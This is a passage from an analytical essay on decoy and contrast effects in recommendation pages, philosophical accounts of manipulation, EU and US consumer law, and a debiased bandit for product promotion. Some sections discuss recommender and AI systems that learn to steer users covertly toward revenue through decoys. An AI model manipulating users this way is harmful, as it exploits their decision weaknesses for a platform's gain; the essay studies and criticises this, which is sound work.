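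### When comparison misleads

Joint judgment uses more information, but it can exaggerate a trivial difference. Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), a summary of a paper by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes two CD changers. One holds 5 discs and has 0.003% sound distortion, and the other holds 20 discs and has 0.01%. People judging them separately would pay more for the 20-disc model, but people judging them together would pay more for the one with less distortion, although most have no idea whether they could hear the difference. Sunstein concludes that separate judgment can mislead too, because it can neglect something important.

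The exaggeration can be large. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus and to rate how happy they would be on a scale from 1 to 9. Some students compared four possible sales figures, and others considered only one.

| Copies sold | Predicted happiness, comparing all four figures | Happiness, considering one figure |
|---|---|---|
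| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared several sales figures thought that selling 80 copies instead of 240 would make a huge difference, but students who saw only one figure were about equally happy whichever it was. Hsee and Zhang argue that people often choose by comparing options and then live with only the one they chose. A product page with a specification table could therefore lead someone to pay for a sharper screen that they stop noticing within a week. However, the students only imagined their sales, and those who saw one figure may have given similar ratings because people can't place a single number on a scale.

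In *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, Jian (2025) turns this dependence on the list into a philosophical objection to treating comparisons as the basis of rational choice. In one example, a buyer who wants a status symbol thinks a Jaguar is expensive enough only because the alternative is an extremely cheap Kia. Buying the Jaguar removes the Kia as an option, and the Jaguar then seems less impressive.

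This argument applies well to decoys, which buyers no longer see once they have bought the target. It is weaker when the buyer learned something true from the comparison. For example, a dictionary with 20,000 entries still has more than one with 10,000 when the buyer can no longer see the smaller one. Jian also assumes that buyers stop thinking about options they can no longer choose, but some people keep comparing for years.

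### Is there a preference to recover?

Much of economics assumes that people have stable preferences, which the context of a choice can distort. On this view, a recommender should estimate the influence of neighboring items and remove it before ranking, as Krause and colleagues' models do for competition. If the estimate is good, what remains is the person's real taste.

People may have stable tastes without knowing what they are. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who learns their fixed tastes from experience, while a platform decides which goods they experience together. Suppose someone always hears two songs on the same playlist and enjoys the pair. They can't tell whether they like both songs or only one until they hear one of them alone. Bundling the goods that the consumer already encounters together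 most often slows this learning, while unusual combinations speed it up.

In this model, people's judgments shift and seem inconsistent even though their underlying tastes never change. A recommender that removed the influence of neighboring items from clicks would recover only what people currently believe about their tastes. If the platform's own playlists had caused a mistaken belief, the system would learn that belief and base its recommendations on it. However, the model concerns goods that people consume together, and people learn much less from merely seeing two products on a page.

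Other researchers think that people often work out a preference at the moment of choice. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found early evidence for this with pairs of gambles, as Hsee recounts. One gamble offered a large chance of a small prize, and the other a smaller chance of a larger prize. People tended to choose the first but set a higher selling price on the second. Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson later modeled preferences as depending on both the current options and those people had seen before.

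If people form their preferences while choosing from a list, there may be no score for an item that holds across lists. Even perfect click predictions for every possible page would give no reason to treat the choices on one page as more genuine than those on another. The recommender's designers would have to decide which conditions make a choice worth respecting, such as enough time and a fair view of the alternatives.

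Constructed preferences needn't be arbitrary. Placing a moldy orange next to a good one didn't change how many people chose apples, probably because people know which fruit they like. A platform could find out where preferences are firm by showing the same two items with different, randomly chosen neighbors. If one item gets more clicks with almost all neighbors, clicks are a reasonable guide to what people want, but if the winner keeps changing, they are weak evidence of which item serves people better.

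Inconsistent choices can also follow a pattern. In *Implicit Preferences*, Cunningham and de Quidt imagine a manager who always hires a woman over an equally qualified man, but always hires the man when their qualifications differ. They interpret this as an explicit preference for women and an implicit preference for men, which shows only when another difference can hide it. A recommender that averaged these choices would learn a weak preference for one or the other and miss the two conflicting preferences. Even a designer who knew both preferences wouldn't know which to serve. Someone who picks a documentary over a reality show when the two are otherwise alike, but the reality show whenever they also differ in length, might want help acting on either preference.

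The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare without deciding which context reveals a person's real preference. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, regardless of what else is available or how the options are presented. If the person chooses one option in some contexts and the other in different contexts, the rule does not rank them.

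Taken literally, this rule would let a platform rank almost no items, because people choose with some randomness and most items are chosen occasionally. A looser version could rank one item above another if people choose it more often on every page that includes both. For the simulated traveler, this would rank the good coach above the worse coach but leave the good coach and the plane unranked, so a recommender following it would have no grounds for moving travelers from one to the other.

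The rule also becomes less decisive as data accumulate, because a new page can overturn a ranking but can't create one between items that have already switched places. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow analysts to set aside choices when separate evidence suggests that the person misunderstood the options. It isn't clear that this exception covers decoys, since the traveler sees the correct time and price of every option on the page and may not have misunderstood anything.

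### Evidence beyond the choice itself

Evidence from outside the choice can settle some of these cases. For the CD changers, a blind listening test would show whether owners can hear the difference in distortion. If they can't, the people who judged the models separately were right to care more about the number of discs.

For most products, a platform would have to ask people later how satisfied they are. It should show the decoy to a random half of visitors and survey visitors from both halves, including those who bought something else or nothing. Comparing only the target's buyers would be misleading, because the decoy changes who buys it. Satisfaction ratings also don't reflect flaws that people never notice. The owner of the smaller dictionary may be happy with it, especially with its intact cover, without knowing how many words it lacks.

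Returns are stronger evidence, since sending something back takes effort. If Jian is right about disappointment, people who bought a product because of a contrast should return it more often, but the difference could be hard to see in the overall return rate. Suppose 100 people would buy a product anyway and 10% of them return it, and a decoy brings in 10 more buyers, of whom 30% return it. The overall return rate rises only from 10% to 11.8%. People also return things because they don't fit or arrive damaged, and keep things they regret buying because returning them is a nuisance.

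A third source is what people decide after reflection. A platform could show a sample of buyers the page with and without the extra item and ask which choice they stand by. The laboratory experiments in *Fast then Slow* came close to this, and the decoy lost almost all its influence once participants had time and an incentive to reconsider. That supports treating the attraction effect as a distortion, at least for choices like those. For the dictionaries, reflection would more likely favor the side-by-side judgment, because the number of entries matters to anyone who looks words up. But Hsee and Zhang cite research in which people who analyzed their reasons gave too much weight to attributes that are easy to put into words.

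Sometimes all of this evidence is consistent with more than one answer. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) relays an example from Sunstein about a woman named Mary, who prefers whichever health insurance plan she starts with, whether it is cheap and basic or expensive and comprehensive. Either way, she would report satisfaction and keep her plan, and she might stand by it after careful thought. Whoever picks the starting plan has to justify it on grounds other than her preference, such as the cost to her or the risk of a large medical bill.

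## Is arranging a list choice architecture or manipulation?

Like the starting plan in Mary's example, the contents of a recommendation page affect what people choose, and somebody has to choose those contents. Choice architecture is the neutral name for any way of presenting options, whether or not anyone means to influence the choice. Calling an arrangement manipulation is an accusation, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about when it is fair. Four arrangements show where they disagree.

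| Name | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| The swap | A page shows two nearly identical cameras, and the shop replaces one with a different kind of camera |
| The bag | The shop shows a bag beside a camera that fits in it |
| The featured flight | A site lists a $200 flight that takes 12 hours and a $400 flight that takes 8. It highlights a real $450 flight that also takes 8 hours, to make the $400 flight look better |
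| The dummy plan | A creator with 300-yen and 500-yen plans adds a 1,000-yen plan with the same rewards as the 500-yen plan, hoping that nobody will buy it |

All four can change what people buy without stating anything false. The swap and the bag do this by adding something people may want. The featured flight and the dummy plan are both decoys, but an airline really charges $450 for the flight, whereas the creator made up the 1,000-yen price for its effect.

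### Nudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized choice architecture in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Rafai and colleagues quote the book's definition of a nudge as a feature of the choice architecture that predictably changes behavior "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Thaler and Sunstein add that people must be able to avoid a nudge with little effort or expense. For example, putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food is not.

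All four arrangements fit this definition. None of them changes a price, and a traveler can ignore the featured flight by scrolling past it. The swap is the least obvious fit, because one camera disappears from the page. Shoppers can search for that camera only if they know it exists, so leaving an item off every page of a large catalog comes close to forbidding it.

The New Republic quotes Sunstein describing nudges as "choice-preserving, low-cost tools". A decoy also preserves every choice and costs almost nothing, so these traits can't distinguish it from a nudge.

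The purpose of a nudge might separate choice architecture from manipulation. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to make people better off by their own judgment. According to Rafai and colleagues, behavioral economists originally used "nudge" only for this, and preferred "sludge" when a seller used similar techniques to profit at consumers' expense. Information-systems researchers then began to call any small interface change that influences decisions a "digital nudge", whatever its effect on the user's welfare, which is how Rafai and colleagues could call their deliberately worse flight a "digital decoy nudge". The word "sludge" has changed meaning too. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, Sunstein uses it for needless barriers, which do not include decoys.

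People's own judgment is also a problematic standard because it depends on the list. A traveler may sincerely prefer a $400 flight while a $450 one is on the screen, but no longer prefer it the next morning.

### Too little deliberation

Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, proposes that an influence is manipulative if it doesn't appeal enough to people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. By this definition, the swap and the bag are clearly not manipulative. A page with two different cameras gives a shopper more to think about than a page with two near-copies, and most people can work out for themselves whether they need a bag.

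It is harder to say whether decoys pass, because they don't seem to bypass thought altogether. In *Fast then Slow*, the attraction effect first grew and then faded as people took longer. A decoy apparently works on people who have thought long enough to see that the $400 flight beats the $450 one, but not long enough to ask whether that is a reason to choose it over the $200 flight.

Whether the arrangement is manipulative therefore depends largely on the rest of the page. A site that lets people sort the flights, save a search and come back tomorrow gives them a fair chance to think the choice through. Showing the same featured flight and decoy beside a countdown clock does not give them that chance.

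Sunstein objects to manipulation because it disrespects people's autonomy and dignity, and because it may lead to choices that serve the manipulator's welfare instead of theirs. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, a reply to critics, Sunstein separates three questions: what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might be justified. Suppose a hospital cafeteria adds a small, overpriced salad so that the large salad looks like a bargain. This is the same trick as the dummy plan, so if the dummy plan is manipulation, the salad is too, though the cafeteria may still have a decent justification.

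### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that manipulation is hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become so. This view remains popular. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on conversational AI, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from that user.

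Travelers can compare the decoy flight's price and duration with those of the $400 flight and tell that it is worse. They can't see that the site picked it *because* it is worse, and the label "Featured" even suggests the opposite. When a camera shop shows a bag, by contrast, the reason is obvious.

However, a test based on hiddenness alone would classify too much as manipulation. Shoppers don't know that the swap took place, since nothing on the page shows that a near-identical camera was there before. The only reason the swap doesn't count as manipulation is that it exploits no weakness, which makes that second half of the definition important.

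The dummy plan is a problem for this account. Anyone who compares the two lists of rewards can see that the extra 500 yen buys nothing, and a subscriber who has heard of decoys will guess why the plan is offered. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could reply that most subscribers haven't heard of decoys. But then the plan would manipulate only the subscribers who haven't.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts that the most influential view treats manipulation as hidden influence, and that more covertness will on average mean more manipulation. But it warns against tying manipulation very closely to covertness, because people can also manipulate openly, such as when a parent guilts someone by sighing that nobody ever visits.

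### Mistakes

The philosopher Robert Noggle argues instead that to manipulate people is to try to get them to make a mistake. The mistake can be a false belief, an inappropriate emotion, or a tendency to give something more weight than it deserves. In a 2018 article on nudges, he applied this to salience, arguing that merely drawing attention to something that matters isn't manipulative, but doing so out of proportion to its importance is.

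The bag passes this test if it fits the camera and the page merely shows it, but fails if the page implies that the camera is unsafe without the bag. The swap passes too, unless the shop removes the near-copy because it is cheaper and shoppers would have wanted to know about it.

With a decoy, the mistake would be to prefer the $400 flight over the $200 one because it is better than the $450 flight. The defense of decoys is that they can give travelers real information. A traveler who doesn't know what fast flights usually cost learns from the $450 flight that someone charges more than $400 for the same speed, so $400 may be a good price.

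Whether this lesson is right depends on which flights the site leaves out. Suppose the full list also contains a $390 flight that takes 8¼ hours. The $400 flight looks ordinary if the site highlights the $390 one and cheap if it highlights the $450 one. Both highlighted flights are real and both prices are correct, but a site that always highlights the worse flight gives travelers a biased sample of the market, and they can't tell unless they read the whole list.

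Even that defense doesn't apply to the dummy plan. No market set its price, so the price isn't evidence of what the rewards are worth. A subscriber who thinks "500 yen is half price" has made the mistake the creator hoped for. On Noggle's account, the dummy plan is the clearest manipulation of the four, although it is less hidden than the featured flight.

A skeptic might object that if the two flights were equally good for this undecided traveler, ending up on the $400 one is not a mistake. I think Noggle can answer that the traveler still acts on a bad reason, and that we can mislead people into choices that happen to suit them, but this answer makes the wrong seem rather small.

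### Indifference

In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), another philosopher, Michael Klenk, rejects the hidden-influence view. He argues that manipulators try to affect people without caring whether their method helps those people see the reasons they have. For example, a salesperson who mentions a camera's weak battery because the customer travels a lot is showing the customer a reason. If the salesperson just says whatever will close the sale, that is manipulation, even if what they say about the battery is true.

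On this view, the two decoys clearly count as manipulation, because their designers picked them for their influence on choices and not for what they reveal. Surprisingly, the swap and the bag may count too. If the shop replaced the near-copy because a test showed more clicks, and would have been just as willing to put it back had the test gone the other way, then it was indifferent to whether the new camera helped anyone choose.

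By this standard, almost any ranker that learns only from engagement manipulates its users, even when it serves them well. That could be a reason to reject Klenk's account, or it could be the correct judgment of such rankers. I lean toward rejecting the account, because a word that applies equally to a helpful camera bag and a dummy plan doesn't help anyone decide which of them to change. Klenk's question is still useful to ask a design team, because the team's choice of metric often shows the answer.

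### Four dimensions instead of a definition

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger use four dimensions instead of one definition to describe how manipulative an AI system is: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward. The paper suggests checking for this with a causal influence diagram, whose arrows run from the system's actions through the person's reactions to the reward. It also points out that the incentive depends on the system's power, so a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, unlike one whose outputs hardly affect them. On the flight site that Rafai and colleagues studied, highlighting a decoy changed almost nothing, so a system trained there with bookings as its reward would have had little incentive to keep doing it.

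The swap and the bag score high on incentives, since both can raise sales, and low on harm. The featured flight scores high on covertness, and we can estimate its harm. The $400 flight costs $200 more than its competitor and saves four hours. Travelers who value an hour at $30 lose $80 by taking it ($200 minus four times $30), and those who value an hour at $45 lose $20. If Huber, Payne and Puto are right that decoys have little influence on people with a clear preference, most people who switch are nearly indifferent, so their losses are closer to $20 than to $80. The total loss can still be large on a site with millions of visitors.

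The next table sets the definitions against the arrangements. It leaves out the four dimensions, which give degrees and not verdicts.

| Is it manipulation? | The swap | The bag | The featured flight | The dummy plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little deliberation (Sunstein) | No | No | Yes, if the page rushes people | Yes, if the page rushes people |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | No | No | Yes | Doubtful, since anyone can compare the rewards |
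| Inducing a mistake (Noggle) | No | No, unless the page exaggerates the need | Yes, if the highlighted price is untypical | Yes |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Yes, if only clicks mattered | Yes, if only sales mattered | Yes | Yes |

### "No list is neutral"

A platform accused of manipulation can argue that every list influences people, and that nobody can be at fault for unavoidable influence. Rafai and colleagues make the factual point that how a site presents options affects at least what people choose. Law & Liberty's *Architects of Manipulation*, a critical review of one of Sunstein's books, takes Sunstein to conclude that we will inevitably depend on whatever environment choice architects happen to create for us.

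Some ways of arranging a list are worse than others, even though none is neutral. Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* opens with Carolyn, who runs school cafeterias and finds that the order of the food changes what children eat. She has to choose some order. She could try to make the children best off, order the food at random, try to match what the children would pick on their own, favor the suppliers who pay the largest bribes, or maximize profit. Nobody would conclude that taking bribes is as good as the rest.

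A platform can rank items by estimated benefit, shuffle them, try to match the preferences people would have for each item on its own, sell the positions, or maximize revenue. Rafai and colleagues note that a designer who knows that presentation affects choices can either limit that effect or increase it to improve the system's performance. These are different aims, even though no arrangement removes the effect entirely.

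The argument that a page must show something also justifies less than it seems to. It is a fair defense of swapping one camera for another, because either choice has some influence. But no page has to highlight a third flight, and the site that Rafai and colleagues studied normally highlighted only two. Nor does any creator have to offer a plan that nobody should buy, so the argument is a poor defense of dummy plans.

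A more useful question is whether the item would be worth including if it had no effect on how people see its neighbors. The bag would be, because some people want a bag. So would the different camera, which is worth more to the shopper when the page doesn't already have a similar one. Neighbors matter here too, but they change the value of the added item. When people can see the $400 flight, the featured flight is useful only to the few who prefer its departure time, and the dummy plan is useful only to a fan who wants to pay extra.

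A drawback of this test is that it also catches accidental decoys. Inferior products can land beside better ones by chance, as on the sites that Mo and colleagues searched, and shoppers presumably react to these decoys as they do to planned ones. But intent makes a difference over many pages. Suppose 1,000 travelers see a decoy and it moves 2% of them. If decoys fall at random, they can still mislead individual travelers, but they favor the expensive flight about as often as the cheap one, so total spending hardly changes. If the site always favors the expensive flight, 20 people each pay $200 more, for a total of $4,000.

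### "An optimizer has no intentions"

If manipulation requires an intention, a ranker that only maximizes a score seems unable to manipulate anyone. If its lists contain decoys that nobody at the company decided to use, then on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, and probably on Noggle's, the lists would influence users without anyone manipulating them.

One reply is to look for the intention in the people who run the system. Engineers choose the objective, managers read the results of live tests, and someone decides to launch. But they may know only that revenue rose by 2%, which doesn't show whether the system found better products or placed worse ones beside expensive ones. Until someone checks, the company is careless rather than scheming. Klenk's account fits this situation better than the others because it requires only indifference.

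Carroll and colleagues take a second approach, defining intent without assuming the system has a mind. On their view, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* adopts, a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. This distinguishes systems that influence people by chance from those that do so systematically to cause an outcome.

In the example of simulated travelers choosing between coaches, a plane and a train, a planner with a perfect model of the travelers would compare what happens with each possible third option. It would add the worse coach only when the effect on the other choices served its objective. That seems enough for intent in this thin sense. An item-level model that only reproduces steering learned from a predecessor's logs is different, because it doesn't compare pages.

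A planner built on the logit model falls in between. It may also add the worse coach, but only because that coach competes less with the good one. In this thin sense, it intends to withhold a strong rival but not to distort a comparison.

So the argument is a partial defense of the model but a weak defense of the company, and it gets weaker with each test the company runs. Once a team has replaced the $450 flight with an irrelevant one and seen bookings of the $400 flight fall, it knows what the featured slot does, and keeping the slot is a decision. The question mostly doesn't arise in law, because consumer law generally considers the effect on buyers, not the seller's state of mind.

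### What European law reaches today

The table shows what the main rules likely cover as of December 2026. "Possibly" means a regulator could argue that a rule applies but might not win.

| Rule | The swap | The bag | The featured flight | The dummy plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | No | Only with a false claim or a hidden charge | Possibly, and more easily with a misleading label | Possibly |
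| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | No | No | Mostly left to consumer law | Mostly left to consumer law |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No | No | Only if significant harm is likely | Only if an AI system is involved and significant harm is likely |
| EU Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | No | Only if the shop adds the bag by default | Plausibly | Less clearly |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | No | Only with deception | Only with a misleading label | Unlikely |

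The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the EU's main law on how businesses may influence consumers. It bans misleading and aggressive practices, blacklists some practices as always unfair, and has a general clause for everything else. Under the general clause, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the behavior of the average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A practice materially distorts behavior if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an *informed* decision and so leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.

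A seller can argue that a decoy doesn't impair consumers' decisions, because it adds a true price to the page, and that a circumspect consumer would see through it. The EU's Court of Justice weakened the second argument in 2024. In *Compass Banca*, a case about an Italian lender that offered loans and insurance together, it accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. But it didn't treat a biased presentation as unfair in itself, so a regulator still has to show that the bias was likely to distort behavior materially in the circumstances.

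That makes the evidence on decoys legally relevant. A travel site could cite the null result of Rafai and colleagues, while a regulator would cite laboratory results and, if it could get them, the site's own data. A subscription page with three clearly priced plans is closer to the laboratory setting, so a regulator could challenge the dummy plan more easily on this evidence. However, the only randomized test of such plans gave no usable estimate of their effect.

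The label can matter more than the arrangement. If the site called the $450 flight "Best value", it would be making a false claim, and the regulator wouldn't need the argument about biases. "Featured" is safer because it is vague. The directive also bans undisclosed payment for a higher place in search results. Where consumers can search the offers of several sellers, the site must explain the main factors behind its ranking, but not why one item appears next to another.

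Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. But its second paragraph exempts practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. This seems to exclude most of the four arrangements, since all of them are ways of selling things to consumers. Article 25 still applies to arrangements with nothing to sell, such as a feed that places posts to keep people scrolling, though a lawyer could argue that such a feed is also a commercial practice. It applies only to platforms, not to a shop that sells its own stock.

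Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behavior. The ban applies only if the system does this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The word "purposefully" doesn't necessarily exempt an optimizer that nobody told to manipulate. Before the law was final, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* proposed reading the word through the thin notion of intent described above. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 go in the same direction, explaining that a system can use manipulative techniques that nobody intended, for example because it learned them from its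 training data.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation would be hard to apply to any of the four arrangements because it requires significant harm. Losing $20 on a flight isn't significant. A lender whose ranker places a terrible loan beside a merely bad one on a page for people already in debt could come much closer. The Act also has a separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

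### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the 2005 directive and apply directly in every member state. It keeps the substance of the old directive, including the general clause and the blacklist, and adds rules on deceptive design, influencers, personalization and addictive features. The Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the act enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (2026) reports that when Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, discussed the act later in November, the Commission and the legislators were still working on it along with several other changes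 to the EU's digital rules.

Article 10 of the proposal would forbid traders from designing or running online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or to otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that it would bind every trader with an online interface, without the exemption. A breach would also automatically count as unfair, so a regulator would no longer have to argue about professional diligence. In some cross-border cases, the Commission itself could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

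There would also be a blacklist. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) mentions fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, adds false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. None of these is a decoy, but the ban on pre-ticked extras would affect the bag, which a shop could show beside the camera but not put in the basket by default. Buyers can already reclaim the money for extras that a seller added this way. The practice closest to featuring a flight comes from the consultation before the proposal. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* reports that the consultation asked about creating a false impression that the option the trader prefers is the only one. A site that highlights three flights above a full list doesn't create that impression.

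A regulator who wanted to stop decoys would therefore have to rely on the general ban in Article 10 and its word "manipulate", so the philosophers' disagreement could decide cases. If a court took manipulation to mean hidden influence, the featured flight would be at risk of breaching the ban, while the dummy plan might be allowed because anyone can compare the rewards. If the court took it to mean inducing a mistake, the dummy plan would be the worse of the two. Article 10 is also a rule about interfaces. Highlighting a flight is clearly interface design, but creating and pricing a plan is arguably product design, and the page displays that plan honestly.

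The Commission's description of dark patterns doesn't help much. Osborne Clarke quotes it as "unfair commercial practices" in the design of interfaces that can lead consumers to take decisions they wouldn't have taken otherwise. The bag and the swap can also change decisions, and a page that changed nobody's decisions would be pointless, so only the word "unfair" can separate manipulation from choice architecture.

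In May, the DSA Observatory (2026) called the act an opportunity to blacklist unacceptable manipulative, deceptive and addictive designs. The Commission could later add patterns to the blacklist without new legislation, but only to its digital part. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) regard this limit as a flaw. If the Commission banned dummy plans online, a gym could still print one on its price list.

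The proposal also recognizes that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, not only because of age or disability, so a decoy might be unfair on a page of funeral plans but not on a page of cameras. Sibony and colleagues list AI agents among the topics that need a closer look. It isn't obvious how a court would apply a ban on manipulating consumers to a page that steers only the software shopping for them.

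### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general law against manipulative design. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices, and most states have similar laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces Section 5, considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice.

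Neither the featured flight nor the dummy plan involves a false statement, so calling either one deceptive would require a misleading label or omission. In a 2020 case, the FTC alleged that LendEDU, a site that compared student loans and other financial products, presented its rankings as objective while selling higher positions to the companies it ranked. LendEDU settled. A travel site that described its featured flight as an unbiased pick would risk the same allegation.

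Unfairness is a separate test with three parts. The practice must be likely to cause substantial injury, consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. The first part is easier to meet than the harm requirement in the EU's AI Act, because the FTC has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial. If a decoy costs 20 in every 1,000 travelers $20 each, a site with 50 million travelers a year costs them $20 million. The second part is harder to meet, because a traveler can avoid the loss by booking the $200 flight on the same screen.

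The FTC's best-known recent action on interface design fits this pattern. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without clear consent and made it hard to cancel. By contrast, someone who picks the 500-yen plan because a 1,000-yen plan is also on the list has knowingly chosen it, and so has little basis for a complaint under US law.

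## How can a designer prevent exploitative arrangements?

The law doesn't prohibit most decoys, so the recommender's designers largely decide what appears beside a product. Most directly, they can stop the system from promoting a product based on the items shown with it.

### Separating a product from its companions

Nota, Theocharous and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Contrast Effect Exploitation in Recommendations*, describe an online shop that makes two choices for each visitor. It picks one product to promote, then picks two similar products to show beside it. The chance that the visitor buys product $i$ when it appears in group $g$ is

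$$r(i,g) = r_i + b(d(g))$$

Here $r_i$ is the product's "unbiased" conversion rate, the chance that the visitor would buy it if no other product influenced them. The second term, $b$, is the contrast effect, which depends only on $d(g)$, a single score for how much the three products in the group differ. Konigsberg's table needs a number for every pair of items, whereas Nota and colleagues use one curve for the whole catalog.

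The shop sees only whether people buy, so it has to estimate the two parts from sales. Suppose it has these figures for two cameras.

| Camera | Companions | Buyers per 100 visitors |
|---|---|---|
| A | Moderately similar | 5 |
| A | Very different | 3 |
| B | Very different | 4 |

A shop that maximizes sales would promote camera A with moderately similar companions. But those companions appear to add 2 points (first two rows), and B appears to beat A by 1 point when the companions are equally different (last two rows), so the method promotes B.

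We can't tell from these figures how well either camera would sell alone. Being shown with very different items might lower every camera's rate by a point, in which case the standalone rates would be 4 and 5 instead of 3 and 4. The shop needs only the order of the two cameras, which is the same either way.

With thousands of sales, a linear regression does the same job. It estimates one number per product, plus a set of weights $w$ that give the curve its shape:

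$$\hat r(i,g) = \hat r_i + w^{\top}\phi(d(g))$$

The function $\phi$ turns the similarity score into several standard shapes, such as waves, so the curve can rise and fall. Nota and colleagues think a realistic curve would peak at some middle distance and flatten out where the products are nearly identical or have little in common.

If every camera had companions at the ideal distance, each would gain the same 2 points, and both ways of choosing would promote the same camera. In this model, contrast misleads the shop only because the available companions add more points to some products than to others.

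### Learning while selling

A shop can't wait for perfect data, so Nota and colleagues build the split into a bandit, an algorithm that learns which option is best while it is already serving customers. A standard bandit called UCB1 promotes the product with the highest optimistic estimate:

$$\text{UCB}(i) = \mu_i + C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln \sum_j S_j}{S_i}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the share of visitors who bought product $i$ when the shop promoted it, $S_i$ is how often the shop has promoted it, and $C$ sets how much the shop experiments. After 10,000 promotions in total, the bonus is $0.43C$ for a product promoted 100 times and $0.14C$ for one promoted 1,000 times, which gives neglected products another chance.

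The trouble is that $\mu_i$ includes the contrast effect. The debiased version replaces it with the regression's estimate and bases the bonus on how uncertain that estimate is:

$$\text{CI}^{+}(i) = \hat r_i + k_t \cdot \text{SE}(\hat r_i)$$

$\text{SE}$ is the standard error. The multiplier $k_t$ grows slowly with the number of visitors, so the shop never gives up on a product for good.

A designer can also mix the two, using a dial $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The shop then promotes the product with the highest value of

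$$\beta\,\text{UCB}(i) + (1-\beta)\,\text{CI}^{+}(i)$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is the standard bandit, and at $\beta = 0$ the contrast effect does not affect which product the shop promotes.

Even at $\beta = 0$, the contrast effect influences which products appear beside the promoted one. Nota and colleagues say they aim to pick the best product by its unbiased rate and then *maximize* the contrast effect for it. They choose the companions with ordinary UCB1, which favors whichever ones sell the most. The shop would promote camera B and then look for the neighbors that make B look best. This prevents a mediocre product from being promoted because of the products shown beside it, but it doesn't protect a visitor who is torn between B and something cheaper.

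A designer who wants to protect that visitor can choose the companions another way, such as by their own unbiased rates. Nota and colleagues note that almost any rule for choosing companions works, as long as the shop keeps trying every group. If the shop always showed groups with the same similarity score, the regression couldn't separate the two parts.

### The simulated shop

Nota and colleagues tested the method on simulated customers. They used Amazon reviews to set how much the customers liked each product, and data on which products were viewed together to form the groups. They compared the standard bandit, the debiased one and a mixture with $\beta = 0.5$, running each ten times.

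They measured two kinds of regret. Biased regret is the gap in sales between the best possible page and the page the shop chose. Unbiased regret is the gap in standalone rate between the best product and the one the shop promoted. In the camera example, promoting A has no biased regret but an unbiased regret of 1 point, while promoting B with its very different companions has biased regret but no unbiased regret.

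The standard bandit nearly eliminated biased regret, but its unbiased regret stopped improving. The debiased bandit minimized unbiased regret and still cut biased regret substantially, because some products sell badly whatever they are shown alongside. The mixture led to about as many sales as the standard bandit while promoting better products, which Nota and colleagues call a strict improvement. However, they tested only one mixture and present the results as curves without a statistical test.

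The larger weakness is that Nota and colleagues simulated the contrast effect instead of measuring it. Their simulated customers respond to similarity along a smooth, bell-shaped curve, which is the kind of pattern the regression is designed to detect. They say that checking for real contrast effects is one of the most important next steps.

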